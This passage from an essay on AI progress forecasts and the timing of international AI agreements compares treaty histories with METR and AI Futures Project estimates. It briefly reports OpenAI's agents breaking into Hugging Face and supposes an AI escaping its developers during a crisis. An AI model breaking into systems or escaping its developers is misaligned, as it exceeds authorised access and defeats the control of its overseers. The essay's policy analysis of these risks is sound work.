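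Equal growth in task length also doesn't mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth in earlier years may have been less impressive than it looked.

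METR's original tasks are also ones that a computer can mark, and AI is better at those than at work that needs judgment. For the new version, METR asked models to design tests of AI. Its staff found none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to research next is closer to these tasks than to fixing a program, so a long time horizon on coding tasks does not show that an AI could run a research programme, let alone overpower a country.

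Data from inside AI companies supports some of this caution. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a horizon of roughly three hours at most, far below METR's figures for leading models. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Ramez Naam emphasizes such gaps in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that real work is far messier than tests and that the gap between the two is growing.

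Naam is probably right about how capable agents are but only partly right about how fast they are improving. In March OpenAI's agents completed 23% of tasks of two to four hours, and in October they completed 35% of tasks twice that long. The length of task they could finish at the same low success rate therefore at least doubled in seven months. Naam looks at the length they can finish 80% of the time, which grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts he criticises had implied. Agents' ability to finish hard tasks occasionally seems to be improving faster than their reliability, and a company needs them to be reliable before it can leave research to them.

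The AI Futures Project wrote in August that nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

### Deadlines that move with the forecast

AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed a lot this year. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace all of a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group was somewhat reassured that three methods of predicting this date gave similar answers. Less than three months later, METR's findings at Anthropic badly surprised the group.

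In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from those findings that AI is now progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. Under their most aggressive model, the chance of that happening by November 2026 had been less than 4%. They now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, meaning an AI that a company would rather keep than the world's best human researchers. In August, Kokotajlo, the group member who expected the fastest progress, had put the chance of this before 2029 at 50%. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all office work will arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

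The new dates depend heavily on one estimate. METR's 95% confidence interval for Anthropic's acceleration since October 2025 runs from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also warned that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would exaggerate the change. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this conclusion. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR saying she wants far more and better evidence. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

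Governments would have much more time if slower forecasts proved right. In August Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project gave a 60% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's programmers by January 2030, and 80% by January 2035. He has since joined his colleagues in expecting much faster progress. Zvi would be surprised but not shocked if no one had built anything close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028, even without a deliberate slowdown. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's transformative effects to take decades.

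AI that automates AI research could arrive well before hospitals and tax offices change how they work, so these forecasts conflict less than they seem. But Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the usual idea of superintelligence, so part of the disagreement is about what AI can become.

The next table uses the treaty timelines to show the year in which governments would have had to make the first serious proposal in order to have a framework in force by each forecast date. It includes early and late dates, with 2050 illustrating a world in which advanced AI takes decades to arrive.

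| Forecast | At the AI Act's pace | At the Montreal Protocol's pace | At the Non-Proliferation Treaty's pace | At the Chemical Weapons Convention's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027: superhuman AI researcher (Lifland and colleagues) | 2024 | 2021 | 2015 | 1998 |
| 2030: superintelligence (Plan A, if governments do nothing decisive) | 2027 | 2024 | 2018 | 2001 |
| 2050: illustrative late date | 2047 | 2044 | 2038 | 2021 |

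The first two rows date different events, so they do not contradict each other. If the first row is right, no treaty will be ready in time at any of these speeds, and only a pause could help. Lifland and colleagues want the whole industry to pause first and governments to negotiate afterwards. On the guesses above, that pause would have to last about three years, which is a lot to ask of companies when their only recent example is a six-week delay. If the second row is right, governments could finish in time only by starting next year and matching the fastest example. If the third row is right, they could take as long as they did over nuclear weapons.

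Zvi sensibly concludes from this uncertainty that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 deadline allows, or if it has no fallback should AI take longer. Monitoring equipment meets both requirements well, because it is cheap compared with the data centres it would track and would be useful whenever talks succeeded. A permanent ban on research signed in a panic would be a poor choice if dangerous AI turned out to be decades away.

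### How long agreements hold

Plan A needs the United States and China to keep their agreement for about ten years, and the treaty halt could have to last for decades. Two nuclear weapons agreements show how such commitments can end.

Iran and six world powers agreed a nuclear deal in July 2015. It took effect in January 2016, and the United States left two years and four months later, in May 2018. International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. President Trump left because he considered the terms too weak. He objected, among other things, that some of them would expire and that they did not cover Iran's missiles. The deal was a political commitment that the US Senate had never ratified, so a new president could leave it with one decision.

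Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. It would have needed two or three months to produce enough uranium for a bomb before the deal, and about a year under it. By early 2023 a senior US defence official put the time at about 12 days, so the deal's collapse left the other powers with less warning than they had before they signed. The collapse of an AI deal could also leave countries with less warning than before if computing power kept growing while the deal lasted, which is Davidson's worry about Plan A.

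New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, lasted much longer, from February 2011 to February 2026. It weakened before it expired. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over American support for Ukraine. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021, and they had no successor ready.

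One of these agreements ended because a new government disliked the terms, and the other because a war had ruined relations. Neither ended because inspectors caught someone cheating, so better monitoring of chips would not prevent similar failures. An AI agreement that lasted from 2030 to 2040 would have to survive at least two US presidential elections, and perhaps a crisis over Taiwan.

If an agreement had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only a 21% chance of lasting 30. To have an 80% chance of surviving, it would need an annual risk of about 2% over ten years, or less than 1% over 30. The real risk would vary with elections and disputes, but a long halt would need far more stability than a ten-year slowdown.

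One response is to make the first agreement openly temporary. Forethought gives the example of Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Countries other than the United States were more willing to join because the first terms were not final. But an end date gives each side a chance to leave, as New START showed. Renewal could be automatic unless a member objected. Forethought also suggests that a law could expire after a certain amount of computation instead of a number of years, which would bring a review forward if AI developed quickly.

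### Waiting for a crisis

Astral Codex Ten justifies publishing Plan A now by citing the economist Milton Friedman's idea that real political change happens only in a crisis and is shaped by whoever has a plausible plan ready. The history Chesterman recounts fits this idea, as does his example of the taboo on chemical weapons, which owes much to the gas attacks of the First World War. If they are right, pressing governments to sign now may be wasted effort, and experts should draft terms and build equipment instead.

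The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 fits this view well. Within ten months the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Diplomats had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, so much of the work was already done. The crisis gave both governments the political will to ban the tests they could detect from a distance, but they still could not agree on the inspections needed to verify a ban on underground tests.

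Other shocks have made rivals less willing to deal. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane two weeks before a summit in Paris, where leaders had hoped to make progress on the same test ban. The summit collapsed. In 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the United States proposed a detailed plan to put atomic energy under international control. Few doubted the danger, but the United States wanted to keep its bombs until controls were in place, while the Soviet Union wanted them banned first, and the plan failed.

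An AI disaster could easily set back cooperation, as the U-2 incident did, rather than encourage it, as the Cuban missile crisis did. If software shut down hospitals in Shanghai, Chinese officials might not know whether an AI had escaped its developers or the American government had ordered an attack. They would have good reason to want control of their own AI quickly. The crisis could also be too short for countries to reach an agreement. The 1963 test ban treaty came about ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, which was fast for diplomacy, but an intelligence explosion might be over in that time.

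Concern also fades when nothing happens. Chesterman recalls that within two years of the Bletchley Park summit, Britain and the United States had renamed their AI safety institutes, and the 2025 summit was about "AI action". Smaller shocks can still change how companies behave. Recorded work on safety and alignment at OpenAI rose by 77% between January and September 2026, and the increase accelerated after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI could respond this way without reaching an agreement with anyone else.

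Chesterman also describes a dilemma, named after the scholar David Collingridge, that makes it hard to time regulation. Governments can control a technology most easily when it is new, but they don't yet know what to control. By the time the dangers are clear, control is much harder. For example, rules signed in 2023 might have focused on chatbots and missed agents.

Governments could partly avoid this by signing an agreement early that takes effect later. Forethought discusses "if... then" commitments, which would apply only after a specific event, such as the start of an intelligence explosion. Governments would give up little when they signed, and would not have to negotiate during an emergency. The difficulty is telling whether the trigger has been met. Suppose the United States and China had agreed to halt training once AI research at any company moved at twice its old pace. METR's best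 estimate for Anthropic is 1.9 times, with a range that extends well to either side of two, and most of the evidence is secret. The two governments would now be arguing about whether the halt had taken effect, and neither could point to a comparable measurement of any Chinese company.
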